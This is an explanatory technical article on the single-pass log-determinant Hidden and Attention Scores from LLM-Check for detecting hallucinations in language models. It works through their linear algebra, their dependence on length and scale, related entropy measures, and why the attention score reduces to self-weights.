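# Single-pass log-determinant scores over token hidden states and attention maps

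## What are single-pass log-determinant scores?

Single-pass log-determinant scores are numbers computed from the internal states of a large language model to detect hallucinations, meaning output that is false or that the supplied material does not support. "Single-pass" means that researchers only need to run a model once over a finished text, without generating further answers or training a classifier. The Hidden Score is the log-determinant of a table that compares the model's vectors for every pair of tokens (words or word pieces) in the text. The Attention Score is the log-determinant of the tables that record how much each token draws on the others. *LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) introduced both, along with some simpler scores that use the model's output probabilities. It was one of the first methods to use attention to detect hallucinations, according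 to *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026).

In their conference slides, Sriramanan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about notable alumni of Monta Vista High School in Cupertino, California. The chatbot Claude 3 Sonnet answered with a fluent list that included Kamala Harris, class of 1981, who actually finished high school in Quebec. The false entry has the same form as the others, so a reader would have no reason to doubt it from the wording.

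*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares 16 detectors, describes the standard setup, in which a detector gives each whole answer one score and a higher score means a higher risk of hallucination. Detectors are usually evaluated by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a random hallucinated answer scores above a random correct one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that hallucinated answers tend to score lower than correct ones.

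### How a language model processes text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-2, an open model from Meta used in many of these experiments, splits "Tyrannosaurus" into five tokens. The model represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises that vector until the model can predict the next token, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) explains. A token's hidden state is its vector after a given layer. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 entries.

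Within a layer, information passes between tokens only through attention. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes each head as gathering information from the current and earlier positions, in proportions it computes for each text, and adding the result to the current position. A head's attention map is the table of those proportions. Row *j* contains the proportions for token *j*, so the third row might show that the third token gives 0.5 of its attention to the first token, 0.3 to the second and 0.2 to itself. Every row sums to one, and the share a token gives to itself is its self-weight.

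The causal mask prevents each token from attending to later ones. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer architecture, implements the mask by setting the scores for later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax converts scores into attention weights, so those weights are zero. The attention map therefore has only zeros above its diagonal, which makes it lower triangular.

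A model generates text one token at a time, appending each token to the text before producing the next. In teacher forcing, the researcher instead feeds in a finished text, prompt and answer together, and records the hidden states and attention maps without generating any tokens. Because of the causal mask, the internal states at each token depend only on that token and those before it. If the same model wrote the answer, a teacher-forced pass over the same tokens therefore recovers the states it had during generation, up to rounding error.

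The last concept needed is the determinant, a single number computed from a square matrix. Its absolute value is the volume of the slanted box whose edges are the matrix's columns. With the columns (3, 0) and (1, 2), the box is a parallelogram with base 3 and height 2, and the determinant is 6. If both columns pointed the same way, the parallelogram would be flat and the determinant would be zero. For matrices with hundreds of columns, determinants become extremely large or small, so researchers work with the logarithm.

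### One answer and nothing to compare it with

By 2024 there were several ways to detect hallucinations, and most needed something besides the answer. SelfCheckGPT, for example, has the model answer the same prompt many times and checks whether the extra answers support the first one. Other systems look claims up in a database or train a model on labelled examples of true and false text. Sriramanan and colleagues object that each of these methods requires extra time, memory or labelled data. They also doubt the premise behind comparing answers, which is that most of them are correct, because a model often repeats the same error.

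They therefore took on the narrower problem of deciding whether a single fixed answer to a prompt contains a hallucination, using no further samples, reference documents or training. (They also ran tests in which references or extra answers were available.) They still assume that the model's training data covers the topic reasonably well, since otherwise nothing inside the model could be used to distinguish true statements about it from false ones.

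A language model cannot change a token after generating it, so if the token is a mistake, the model continues with text that is likely to follow it. Yet when the same model answers the same prompt repeatedly, some answers don't contain the error. Sriramanan and colleagues infer that the model retains information about the correct version, and that its internal states should differ when it processes a false one. This is a fairly loose conjecture. A model could sometimes produce the truth without its hidden states changing in any consistent way on false text, and only experiments can settle whether they do. Experiments are also needed to show whether a determinant rises or falls on false text, because the argument gives no reason to expect a rise.

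The hypothesis also doesn't specify which internal states to examine. The authors chose the two that show relations between tokens, the attention maps and the hidden states taken together. They left out the feed-forward network, the other main component of a layer, because it processes each position separately.

### The two formulas

Suppose the prompt and the answer together have *m* tokens, and each hidden state has *d* entries. At layer *l*, stack the hidden states side by side as the columns of a matrix $H_l$ of size *d* × *m*. Multiplying its transpose by the matrix itself gives the Gram matrix $H_l^{\top}H_l$, of size *m* × *m*, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the inner product of the hidden states of tokens *i* and *j*. The Hidden Score is

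$$
\text{Hidden Score}_l \;=\; \frac{1}{m}\,\log\det\!\left(H_l^{\top}H_l\right) \;=\; \frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\sigma_i ,
$$

where $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_m$ are the singular values of $H_l$, which measure how far the set of vectors extends along *m* perpendicular directions. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, read the score as the log-volume that the hidden states span, with a larger volume indicating a more diffuse set of vectors. Sriramanan and colleagues call the Gram matrix a covariance matrix, although their formula does not subtract a mean first. They tried a centred version as well and saw no noticeable difference.

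For the Attention Score, let the layer have *a* heads, and let $A_{l,i}$ be the attention map of head *i*, of size *m* × *m*. The maps of one layer together fill an array of size *a* × *m* × *m*. Then

$$
\text{Attention Score}_l \;=\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{a}\log\det A_{l,i} \;=\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{a}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log\,(A_{l,i})_{jj} .
$$

The second equality holds because the maps are triangular, so their determinants depend only on the diagonal entries, which are the self-weights. Self-weights lie between zero and one, so their logarithms, and therefore the score, are never positive.

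Published versions differ in how they combine the heads. Sriramanan and colleagues write only that they "aggregate" them. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) treats the original score as a sum over heads, as in the formula above, while Yeats and colleagues also divide by the number of heads. That number is constant within one model, so both versions rank answers the same way and give the same AUROC, but a threshold for one version will not carry over to the other.

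Both formulas divide by *m* because a log-determinant adds up one term per token and would otherwise depend heavily on the length of the text. The result is an average over all tokens, including those in the prompt. For a 300-token text, each layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 produces 32 attention maps of size 300 × 300 and a 4,096 × 300 matrix of hidden states, whose Gram matrix is 300 × 300.

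The Hidden Score and the Attention Score describe relations among the tokens of a single text. They are easy to confuse with the EigenScore from *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which measures how much separate answers to the same prompt disagree. *INSIDE* samples ten answers, reduces each to a single vector and takes the log-determinant of the 10 × 10 covariance matrix of those vectors.

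### From a score to a verdict

To check an answer, the user feeds the prompt and the answer into the model as one sequence, with the model's usual markers between them. A single teacher-forced pass produces the hidden states and attention maps, which give one Hidden Score and one Attention Score for each layer. The user picks one of the two scores at one layer, and the detector flags the answer as a hallucination if that score reaches a threshold.

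This procedure requires no training, but someone has to choose the layer and the threshold, and choosing them well requires at least a few answers whose correctness is already known. Sriramanan and colleagues report results for the layer that performed best on each dataset. For a 32-layer model, they recommend layers somewhat past the middle, around layer 20.

For both scores, a value above the threshold counts as a sign of hallucination. One example compares a true and an altered version of a blog article about a television programme on dinosaurs. The altered version changes the programme's title from "The Ballad of Big Al" to "The Song of Big Al", the Allosaurus to a Tyrannosaurus, and the Discovery Channel to the National Geographic Channel. In a middle layer of Llama-2, the mean logarithm of the self-weights, averaged over heads, was −5.42 across the tokens of the false title and −5.85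 across those of the true one. It was −5.83 for the false channel name and −6.60 for the true one, and −5.62 for the false phrase about the dinosaur and −5.91 for the true one.

With the logarithm undone, a value of −5.42 corresponds to a typical self-weight of about 0.44 per cent, and −5.85 to about 0.29 per cent. In both versions, nearly all of the tokens' attention went to other tokens, and the typical self-weights differed by only about 0.15 percentage points. This pair was chosen partly because both versions have the same number of tokens, so it illustrates how the score is meant to be read but cannot show how often that reading is right.

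Yeats and colleagues adopt the same direction for both scores, but it is not universal. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) takes high values of closely related scores as a sign of reliable reasoning. Neither formula refers to truth, so each study has to establish the direction from data.

### Scoring the answers of a closed model

Companies that sell access to a model usually return its text but not its hidden states or attention maps. Sriramanan and colleagues therefore use an open model, such as Llama-2, as a substitute. They feed it the prompt and the closed model's answer by teacher forcing, and compute the scores from the open model's internal states. In one set of tests, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored answers from GPT-4, Mistral-7B and larger versions of Llama-2.

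A substitute model can score the answer because teacher forcing works on any text, whoever wrote it. Yeats and colleagues rely on this when they score answers they composed from templates, because the model has no "awareness" that it did not generate the words. A substitute's score describes how the substitute processes the answer and gives no direct information about what happened inside the model that wrote it. If the substitute's training data did not cover the topic, the assumption behind the method fails, even if the original model was well trained on the topic. Choosing a layer is also harder, as Sriramanan and colleagues acknowledge, because the layers of one model do not correspond in any simple way to those of another.

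They call this arrangement "black-box" detection because the original model stays closed. Li and colleagues use the term more strictly, for methods that use only generated text, without token probabilities or internal states. A log-determinant score always needs the internal states of some model, so at least one open model must be available. Sriramanan and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation of their method, though they consider it mild.

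## What does the log-determinant of the hidden states measure?

For a 300-token text, one layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 produces about 1.2 million numbers, and the Hidden Score reduces them to one. Yeats (2026), in *HoTSoS Talk Eric Yeats*, describes the score as a measure of how "diffuse" the hidden states are. Hidden states can be diffuse because the vectors are long, because they point in many different directions, or both. Deriving the score in three ways lets us distinguish these causes.

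### Singular values and volume

Assume for now that the text has no more tokens than a hidden state has entries, so that *m* ≤ *d*. The matrix of hidden states has a singular value decomposition $H = USV^{\top}$, where the columns of *U* and *V* are perpendicular unit vectors and *S* is a diagonal matrix containing the singular values. Since $U^{\top}U$ is the identity matrix, the Gram matrix is

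$$
H^{\top}H \;=\; VSU^{\top}USV^{\top} \;=\; VS^{2}V^{\top}.
$$

Its eigenvalues are therefore the squared singular values, $\lambda_i=\sigma_i^2$. The determinant of a matrix is the product of its eigenvalues, so

$$
\text{Hidden Score} \;=\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\lambda_i ,
$$

which is the average log eigenvalue of the Gram matrix. Replacing each $\lambda_i$ with $\sigma_i^2$ gives the formula in singular values, with its factor of 2. *CLAWS* (2025), which uses the score as a baseline for detecting creativity in model-written solutions, leaves out that factor, so its version gives half the value.

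The second derivation treats the hidden states as the edges of a slanted box. With two tokens, the determinant of the Gram matrix is

$$
\lVert h_1\rVert^2\lVert h_2\rVert^2-(h_1\cdot h_2)^2 \;=\; \lVert h_1\rVert^2\lVert h_2\rVert^2\sin^2\theta ,
$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. This is the squared area of the parallelogram they form. The same holds for any number of tokens: the determinant is the squared *m*-dimensional volume of the box, even though the box sits in a space of *d* dimensions and *H* itself, not being square, has no determinant. Yeats and colleagues call the score a log volume. Strictly, it is the logarithm of the squared volume, divided by the number of tokens.

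A small example has three tokens with hidden states $h_1=(2,0,0)$, $h_2=(1,1,0)$ and $h_3=(1,1,1)$. Their Gram matrix is

$$
H^{\top}H=\begin{pmatrix}4&2&2\\2&2&2\\2&2&3\end{pmatrix},
$$

with eigenvalues of about 7.11, 1.52 and 0.37. Their product is 4, so the box has a volume of 2, and the Hidden Score is (log 4)/3, or 0.46. (All logarithms here are natural.)

A log-determinant can also be interpreted as an entropy, which is how Chen and colleagues justify their EigenScore. The differential entropy of a multivariate Gaussian (a measure of how spread out the distribution is) equals half the log-determinant of its covariance matrix plus a constant. This argument applies only loosely to the Hidden Score, because it requires treating the tokens as the variables and the 4,096 entries of each hidden state as independent draws from a Gaussian. Nothing in a language model guarantees that the entries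 are independent or Gaussian, and the volume interpretation doesn't require them to be.

### Adding one token at a time

The third derivation uses the QR factorisation, $H=QR$, where the columns of *Q* are perpendicular unit vectors and *R* is upper triangular. The Gram–Schmidt procedure constructs it token by token. It starts with the first hidden state and records its length as $r_1$. From each later hidden state, it subtracts the part that some weighted sum of the earlier ones can reproduce, and records the length of the remainder as $r_j$. These lengths form the diagonal of *R*. Because $H^{\top}H=R^{\top}R$, the determinant is the product of their squares, and

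$$
\text{Hidden Score} \;=\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log r_j^{2},
\qquad r_j=\text{distance from } h_j \text{ to the span of } h_1,\dots,h_{j-1}.
$$

The span of a set of vectors is the set of all their weighted sums. The first token has no earlier vectors, so $r_1$ is the length of its vector, which is 2 in the example. The second vector, (1, 1, 0), has a part (1, 0, 0) along the first. Subtracting that part leaves (0, 1, 0), so $r_2$ is 1. The first two vectors span the horizontal plane, and the third is at a distance of 1 from it, so $r_3$ is also 1. The squared distances are 4, 1 and 1, and their product is again 4.

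This is probably the most useful of the three forms, because it shows what each token contributes. A token raises the total if its hidden state lies more than one unit from the span of the earlier ones, and lowers the total if it lies closer. A score of *s* corresponds to a geometric mean distance of $e^{s/2}$, which is 1.26 in the example.

If the third hidden state changes to (1, 1, 0.1), it nearly repeats the second. Its distance from the plane drops from 1 to 0.1, the determinant from 4 to 0.04, and the score from 0.46 to −1.07. The third token now contributes log 0.01, or −4.61, to the sum, while the first contributes 1.39. Another token's distance would have to grow tenfold to cancel the effect of this near-repeat.

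The logarithm causes this imbalance. It rises slowly for large distances and falls without limit as a distance approaches zero, so near-repeats can dominate the sum. Because the formula divides by *m*, their effect on the final score depends on how common they are. In a 300-token text, shrinking one token's distance tenfold lowers the score by only 0.015. Doing so for 100 tokens lowers it by 1.54, the same drop as in the example, where one token in three changed.

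A hidden state can have this effect without resembling any single earlier one. Suppose the third vector is (−1, 1, 0.1). It is perpendicular to the second vector and points partly away from the first, but it is only 0.1 away from (−1, 1, 0), which is the second vector minus the first. The determinant is again 0.04 and the score −1.07. The score therefore responds to linear redundancy in general, not only to repetition.

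If two tokens have identical vectors, the determinant is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. This would happen with almost any text if researchers computed the score on the vectors that enter the first layer of a Llama model. These vectors contain no position information, so two occurrences of "the" have the same vector. Attention then makes them differ, because the two words have different positions and follow different text.

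The order of the tokens affects the individual distances but not the determinant. When the tokens are taken in text order, the causal mask keeps the terms for the prompt the same whatever answer follows. Two answers to the same prompt can therefore differ in score only through the terms for the answer tokens and the total number of tokens.

### Length and direction

The distance from a vector to a span cannot exceed the vector's own length, so $r_j\le\lVert h_j\rVert$ for every token. Multiplying these inequalities together gives Hadamard's inequality,

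$$
\det(H^{\top}H)\;\le\;\prod_{j=1}^{m}\lVert h_j\rVert^{2},
$$

where the two sides are equal only if all the hidden states are perpendicular (assuming none is zero). For given edge lengths, in other words, a rectangular box has the largest volume. The inequality makes it possible to split the Hidden Score into two parts:

$$
\text{Hidden Score}\;=\;\underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log\lVert h_j\rVert^{2}}_{\text{length}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\log\det C}_{\text{direction}} .
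$$

Here *C* is the matrix of cosines between the hidden states, which is the Gram matrix after rescaling every vector to length 1. The direction part is zero when the vectors are all perpendicular to each other and negative otherwise.

In the original example, the squared lengths are 4, 2 and 3. The length part is (log 24)/3, or 1.06, and the direction part is −0.60. With the near-repeat, the length part falls to 0.93 and the direction part to −2.00, so nearly all of the change comes from direction. A published Hidden Score gives only the sum, so a reader cannot tell whether hallucinated answers scored higher because their hidden states were longer or because they overlapped less. Reporting the two parts separately would take almost no extra work.

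The length part also makes the score depend on scale. Multiplying every hidden state by a constant *c* multiplies each squared distance by $c^2$, which adds 2 log *c* to the score. Doubling the three vectors in the example raises the score from 0.46 to 1.85 without changing any angle. The ranking of answers and the AUROC stay the same if *c* is the same for every answer, but the ranking can change if hidden states are longer for some answers than for others.

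A threshold is specific to a particular layer of a particular model, partly because the scale of the hidden states varies. Sriramanan and colleagues explain that each layer adds the outputs of its attention and feed-forward components to the existing hidden state, so the typical length of a hidden state can change considerably from one layer to the next. A few dimensions with very large values can also dominate a vector's length, and Chen and colleagues observed many such extreme values in the second-to-last layer of LLaMA-7B.

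*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) separates scale from shape in another way. It compares the log-determinant of the hidden states' covariance matrix with the largest value possible for the same trace (the sum of the eigenvalues). The log-determinant reaches that maximum when all the eigenvalues are equal, so the shortfall, which the paper calls the anisotropy deficit, measures how uneven they are.

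The same idea applied to the Hidden Score gives

$$
\text{Hidden Score}\;=\;\log\frac{T}{m}\;-\;D,
$$

where *T* is the trace of the Gram matrix, or the sum of the squared lengths, and *D* ≥ 0 is the shortfall per token. In the example, the first term is log 3, or 1.10, and *D* is 0.64. With the near-repeat, the first term is 0.98 and *D* rises to 2.06. Unlike the direction part in Hadamard's split, *D* also increases when some vectors are much longer than others, even if they are all perpendicular.

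### Why dividing by the number of tokens is not enough

Dividing by *m* removes what Sriramanan and colleagues call the "explicit dependence on input-length", but the score still depends on length indirectly.

One comes from the geometry. Each new token can add a dimension to the span, and enlarging the span never moves it farther from a given vector, so later tokens tend to have smaller distances. For vectors of equal length pointing in random directions, the expected share of the *j*th vector's squared length that lies outside the span of the first *j* − 1 vectors is 1 − (*j* − 1)/*d*. With 4,096 dimensions, this lowers the average by about 0.04 for a text of 300 tokens and by about 0.30 for a text of 2,000. The difference is equivalent to shortening every vector by about 12 per cent. Hidden states are not random vectors, so these figures cannot predict the effect in a real model, but they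 show that the average depends on text length even in the simplest case.

The prompt is another source of dependence. If the first *n* of the *m* tokens belong to the prompt, the token-by-token formula gives

$$
\text{Hidden Score}\;=\;\frac{n}{m}\,(\text{score of the prompt alone})\;+\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=n+1}^{m}\log r_j^{2}.
$$

Suppose a 100-token prompt has a score of 2 by itself, and each answer token contributes 1. A 50-token answer then gives a total score of 1.67, and a 200-token answer a score of 1.33, although the answer tokens are equally far from the span in both cases. If false answers tend to be shorter than true ones in some dataset, the score could partly separate them because of length alone. Leaving the prompt's terms out of the average would avoid this problem, though the prompt would still affect the distances of the answer tokens.

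When a text has more tokens (*m*) than a hidden state has entries (*d*), the Hidden Score is minus infinity, whatever the text contains. The rank of a Gram matrix (the number of its nonzero eigenvalues) cannot exceed the smaller of the number of vectors and their dimension, as *Layer by Layer* (2025) notes. When *m* exceeds *d*, at least one eigenvalue is therefore zero, which makes the determinant zero. For example, a fourth vector in three-dimensional space always lies in the span of three independent ones, so its distance from that span is zero. For a model with 4,096-entry hidden states, the score is minus infinity for every text longer than 4,096 tokens. A prompt that includes a long report could easily exceed that limit.

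### Centring and the small added constant

Sriramanan and colleagues tried centring with a matrix of the kind used in Chen and colleagues' *INSIDE* and found that it made no noticeable difference to the Hidden Score. They give no figures, but the algebra suggests why the difference should be small.

The centring in *INSIDE* is easy to misread. It inserts the matrix $J_d = I_d-\frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$ between $H^{\top}$ and *H*, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of *d* ones. This subtracts from every entry of a vector the average of that vector's own *d* entries. It does not subtract the average vector. Geometrically, it removes one fixed direction, the one in which all entries are equal. A standard identity for determinants shows that it changes the Hidden Score by

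$$
\frac{1}{m}\log(1-p),
$$

where *p* is the share of a unit vector in that direction (as squared length) that lies within the span of the hidden states. Even if *p* were 0.99, the score of a 300-token text would fall by only 0.015. The finding of no noticeable difference is therefore what one would expect, unless the span contains almost exactly the whole direction.

Subtracting the average hidden state from each hidden state makes the determinant of their Gram matrix exactly zero, because the differences always add up to zero and so are linearly dependent. Anyone who centres this way has to discard the zero eigenvalue or add a regularising term to the matrix before taking the logarithm.

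Researchers usually add a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix. Chen and colleagues compute $\log\det(\Sigma+\alpha I)$ with α = 0.001, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the sampled answers and *I* is the identity matrix. This adds α to every eigenvalue, so none can be zero and the logarithm stays finite. Sriramanan and colleagues print their Hidden Score formula without such a constant.

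The constant hardly changes the logarithm of a much larger eigenvalue, but when an eigenvalue is zero, the constant alone determines the logarithm. If the third vector in the example repeats the second, as (1, 1, 0), the score is −1.61 with a constant of 0.001 and −3.91 with 0.000001. Li and colleagues keep 0.001 in their version of EigenScore, along with double-precision arithmetic and a minimum for the singular values. *HIVE* (2026), which detects hallucinations in diffusion language models, uses 0.000001 for a log-eigenvalue baseline.

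The choice of constant matters most for long texts. With 5,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, at least 904 eigenvalues are zero. They contribute −1.25 to the Hidden Score if the constant is 0.001, and −2.50 if it is 0.000001. The score is then finite, but part of it depends only on the token count and the chosen constant. The simple rule for scale also no longer holds exactly, because a fixed 0.001 is larger relative to short vectors than to long ones. A study that uses a regularised Hidden Score should therefore state the constant and whether the hidden states were rescaled first.

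### Matrix entropy, which does not depend on scale

Matrix entropy is another way to summarise the same eigenvalues. It divides each eigenvalue by the trace, so that the results add up to one like probabilities, and takes their Shannon entropy:

$$
\text{Matrix entropy}\;=\;-\sum_{i=1}^{m}q_i\log q_i,
\qquad q_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\operatorname{trace}(H^{\top}H)} .
$$

(Terms with $q_i=0$ count as zero.) The entropy is zero when one eigenvalue accounts for the whole trace, and reaches its maximum, log *m*, when all the eigenvalues are equal. *Layer by Layer* uses a more general family of these entropies to study how strongly a model's layers compress their input, and Yeats and colleagues tested the Shannon version as a hallucination detector alongside the Hidden Score. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) compares matrix entropy with "LogDet entropy", which is the log-determinant of the Gram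 matrix minus a constant. It describes LogDet entropy as capturing how much volume the data occupy.

Multiplying every hidden state by *c* multiplies every eigenvalue and the trace by $c^2$, so the entropy does not change. The table shows both measures for variants of the three-token example, without any added constant.

| Hidden states | Determinant | Hidden Score | Matrix entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
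| Original, with $h_3=(1,1,1)$ | 4 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Original, all three vectors doubled | 256 | 1.85 | 0.62 |
| Near-repeat, $h_3=(1,1,0.1)$ | 0.04 | −1.07 | 0.42 |
| Exact repeat, $h_3=(1,1,0)$ | 0 | −∞ | 0.42 |
| Near-combination, $h_3=(-1,1,0.1)$ | 0.04 | −1.07 | 0.57 |

If hallucination lengthened every hidden state by the same factor, the Hidden Score would rise but matrix entropy would not change. Entropy also barely distinguishes a near-repeat from an exact one, because an eigenvalue close to zero adds almost nothing to it. In the Hidden Score, such an eigenvalue can outweigh all the others. However, the near-repeat and the near-combination have the same Hidden Score but different entropies.

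The Hidden Score becomes less sensitive to a single dominant direction as the number of tokens grows. For example, 300 mutually perpendicular hidden states of length 1 have a Hidden Score of 0 and a matrix entropy of log 300, or 5.70. Adding the same extra vector to each of them, also of length 1 and perpendicular to all 300, raises one eigenvalue from 1 to 301 and leaves the rest at 1. The Hidden Score rises only to 0.019, because it averages 300 logarithms and only one has changed, but the entropy falls to 3.53, because one direction now accounts for about half of the trace.

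This case matters for hallucination detection because, according to the linear representation hypothesis, models encode high-level concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. If false text shifted all the hidden states along one such direction, the Hidden Score would hardly change, and ordinary differences between texts could easily hide the effect. Matrix entropy could register the shift, but it would respond similarly to any other component that the hidden states share. For the same reason, subtracting the average vector can change the entropy considerably. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* shows that the centred and uncentred matrices differ by a single term built from the mean, and reports both versions of a related spectral measure where the difference matters.

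Dividing by the trace removes the overall scale but not the differences in length between hidden states, so one very long hidden state can still account for most of the trace and keep the entropy low. The original definition of matrix-based entropy, as *Robust and Fast Measure of Information via Low-rank Representation* (2022) presents it, avoids this by normalising each vector's length, so it ignores length entirely and depends only on the cosines between vectors.

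Matrix entropy also depends on the number of tokens, because its maximum is log *m*. In *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, Medina, Isufaj and colleagues (2026) compute a version based on squared eigenvalue shares from the answer's tokens only. They divide it by the logarithm of the answer's length so that it ranges from 0 to 1 for every answer, but its typical value may still change with length. They expect the hidden states of a well-remembered fact to stay close to a few directions and those of an unsupported answer to spread across more, so they too treat a high value as a warning sign.

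*D-Score* (2026) replaces both formulas with a count of the singular values above a threshold set relative to the others, so the score doesn't depend on overall scale. It treats a high count as evidence of hallucination. A near-repeat can lower this count only by removing a direction from it. After that, a closer repeat has no further effect, whereas the Hidden Score keeps falling as the distance shrinks.

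The choice of measure can affect which answers a detector flags. When Yeats and colleagues repeated an answer several times with inconsistent values, the Hidden Score and matrix entropy moved in opposite directions, even though both are supposed to measure how diffuse the hidden states are.

All of these scores are limited because they use only the singular values of the hidden states. Rotating every hidden state in the same way preserves their lengths and the angles between them, so it doesn't change any of the scores. If the states for a false answer were an exact rotation of those for a true one, the two answers would get identical scores, although a trained classifier could still learn to separate them by the directions of the vectors.

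## Why does the attention log-determinant depend only on self-weights?

In the Hidden Score, each token contributes the distance from its hidden state to the span of the earlier ones. The same construction works on the rows of an attention map, and there it gives a much simpler answer. Take a text of three tokens and a head with the map

$$
A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.9&0.1&0\\0.6&0.2&0.2\end{pmatrix}.
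$$

Its self-weights are 1, 0.1 and 0.2.

The first row has length 1. The second row lies 0.1 away from the nearest multiple of the first. These two rows span every vector whose last entry is zero, so the third row lies 0.2 away from their span. The absolute value of a square matrix's determinant is the product of these distances, so here it is 1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Its logarithm is −3.91, and dividing by three tokens gives −1.30, which corresponds to a geometric mean self-weight of 0.27.

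Each row's distance from the span of the earlier rows is exactly that token's self-weight. The token's attention to earlier tokens lies within that span, so it adds nothing to the distance.

### The proof

The determinant of an *m* × *m* matrix is a sum of products, each with a plus or minus sign. Every product takes one entry from each row, and no two entries come from the same column. In a causal attention map, the first row has a nonzero entry only in column 1, so any nonzero product must take that entry. The second row then has only column 2 left, the third only column 3, and so on. A single product survives, the one along the diagonal, and its sign is plus:

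$$
\det A=\prod_{j=1}^{m}A_{jj},
\qquad
\log\det A=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log A_{jj}.
$$

In the example, a product that includes the 0.9 has already used column 1, so it must take a zero from the first row.

Sriramanan and colleagues reach the same result through the eigenvalues, which are the solutions λ of det(*A* − λ*I*) = 0. Subtracting λ from the diagonal leaves the matrix triangular, so this determinant is the product of the terms $A_{jj}-\lambda$. This product is zero only when λ equals a self-weight, so the eigenvalues of the example are 1, 0.1 and 0.2.

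Softmax weights are positive, so the determinant is too, and its logarithm is finite unless a computer rounds a very small self-weight to zero. The first token can attend only to itself, so it contributes log 1 = 0. For a 300-token text, the map has 44,850 weights below the diagonal, and none of them affects the determinant once the self-weights are known. Because each row sums to one, a self-weight fixes the total weight on earlier tokens but not how that weight is split among them.

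### Singular values give the same number

The product of the attention map's singular values does not recover the missing information, because it equals the absolute value of the determinant. This follows from the decomposition $A=USV^{\top}$, in which the determinants of *U* and *V* are each 1 or −1. The Hidden Score uses singular values, and applying its formula to the attention map means taking the log-determinant of $A^{\top}A$, which is exactly twice the log-determinant of *A*.

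The table changes how the third token divides its attention between the first two, keeping its self-weight at 0.2.

| Third row | Eigenvalues | Singular values | Product of singular values | Sum of singular values | Sum of their squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 1, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.48, 0.24, 0.055 | 0.02 | 1.78 | 2.26 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 1, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.42, 0.41, 0.034 | 0.02 | 1.86 | 2.18 |
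| (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 1, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.37, 0.62, 0.024 | 0.02 | 2.01 | 2.26 |

The individual singular values change, and their sum is different for each of the three maps. The sum of their squares equals the sum of the map's squared entries, so it depends on how unevenly the third token divides its attention but not on which token gets the larger share. Only the product is the same in every row. Multiplying the singular values together loses the information about how the third token divides its attention, and a detector that combined them differently could keep some of it.

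*Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* instead derives a Laplacian from each attention map and feeds its largest eigenvalues to a trained classifier. It reports that the Laplacian can predict hallucinations better than the log-determinant. A graph Laplacian is a diagonal matrix of each token's total weight minus the matrix of weights. For a causal map, the Laplacian is also triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. If each total were a row sum, it would equal one, and the eigenvalues would still depend only on the self-weights. Column sums measure how much attention each token receives, so using them makes the eigenvalues depend on the off-diagonal weights too.

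### The eigenvectors are not orthogonal

In an appendix, Sriramanan and colleagues explain that they examine only the eigenvalues because eigenvectors with distinct eigenvalues are orthogonal, which they cite as a standard result. This holds for symmetric matrices, but a causal attention map is symmetric only if every token attends only to itself.

The proof for symmetric matrices shows what goes wrong. Suppose *u* and *v* are eigenvectors with eigenvalues λ and μ. Then

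$$
\lambda\,(u\cdot v)=(Au)\cdot v=u\cdot(Av)=\mu\,(u\cdot v),
$$

so if λ and μ differ, $u\cdot v$ must be zero. The middle step moves *A* from one vector to the other, which requires *A* to equal its own transpose.

The three-token map has these eigenvectors:

- (1, 1, 1) for the eigenvalue 1
- (0, 1, −2) for the eigenvalue 0.1
- (0, 0, 1) for the eigenvalue 0.2

No two of them are perpendicular. The inner product of the last two, for example, is −2.

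The error does not affect the Attention Score, because its formula does not use the eigenvectors, but it does remove the stated reason for ignoring them. If the third row changes to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the eigenvalues stay the same but the eigenvector for 0.1 becomes (0, 1, −4). The eigenvectors therefore contain information about the off-diagonal weights that the eigenvalues lack.

### Two ways for a self-weight to fall

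A self-weight depends on how a token's score for itself compares with its scores for the other tokens it can see. From each token's hidden state, a head computes two vectors, a query and a key. The score $s_{jk}$ that token *j* gives to token *k* is the inner product of *j*'s query and *k*'s key, usually divided by the square root of their dimension. The softmax exponentiates the scores in a row and divides by their sum. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, write the logarithm of a self-weight as

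$$
\log A_{jj}=s_{jj}-L_j,
\qquad
L_j=\log\sum_{k\le j}e^{s_{jk}},
$$

where $L_j$ is the log-sum-exp of the row, a smooth version of its largest score.

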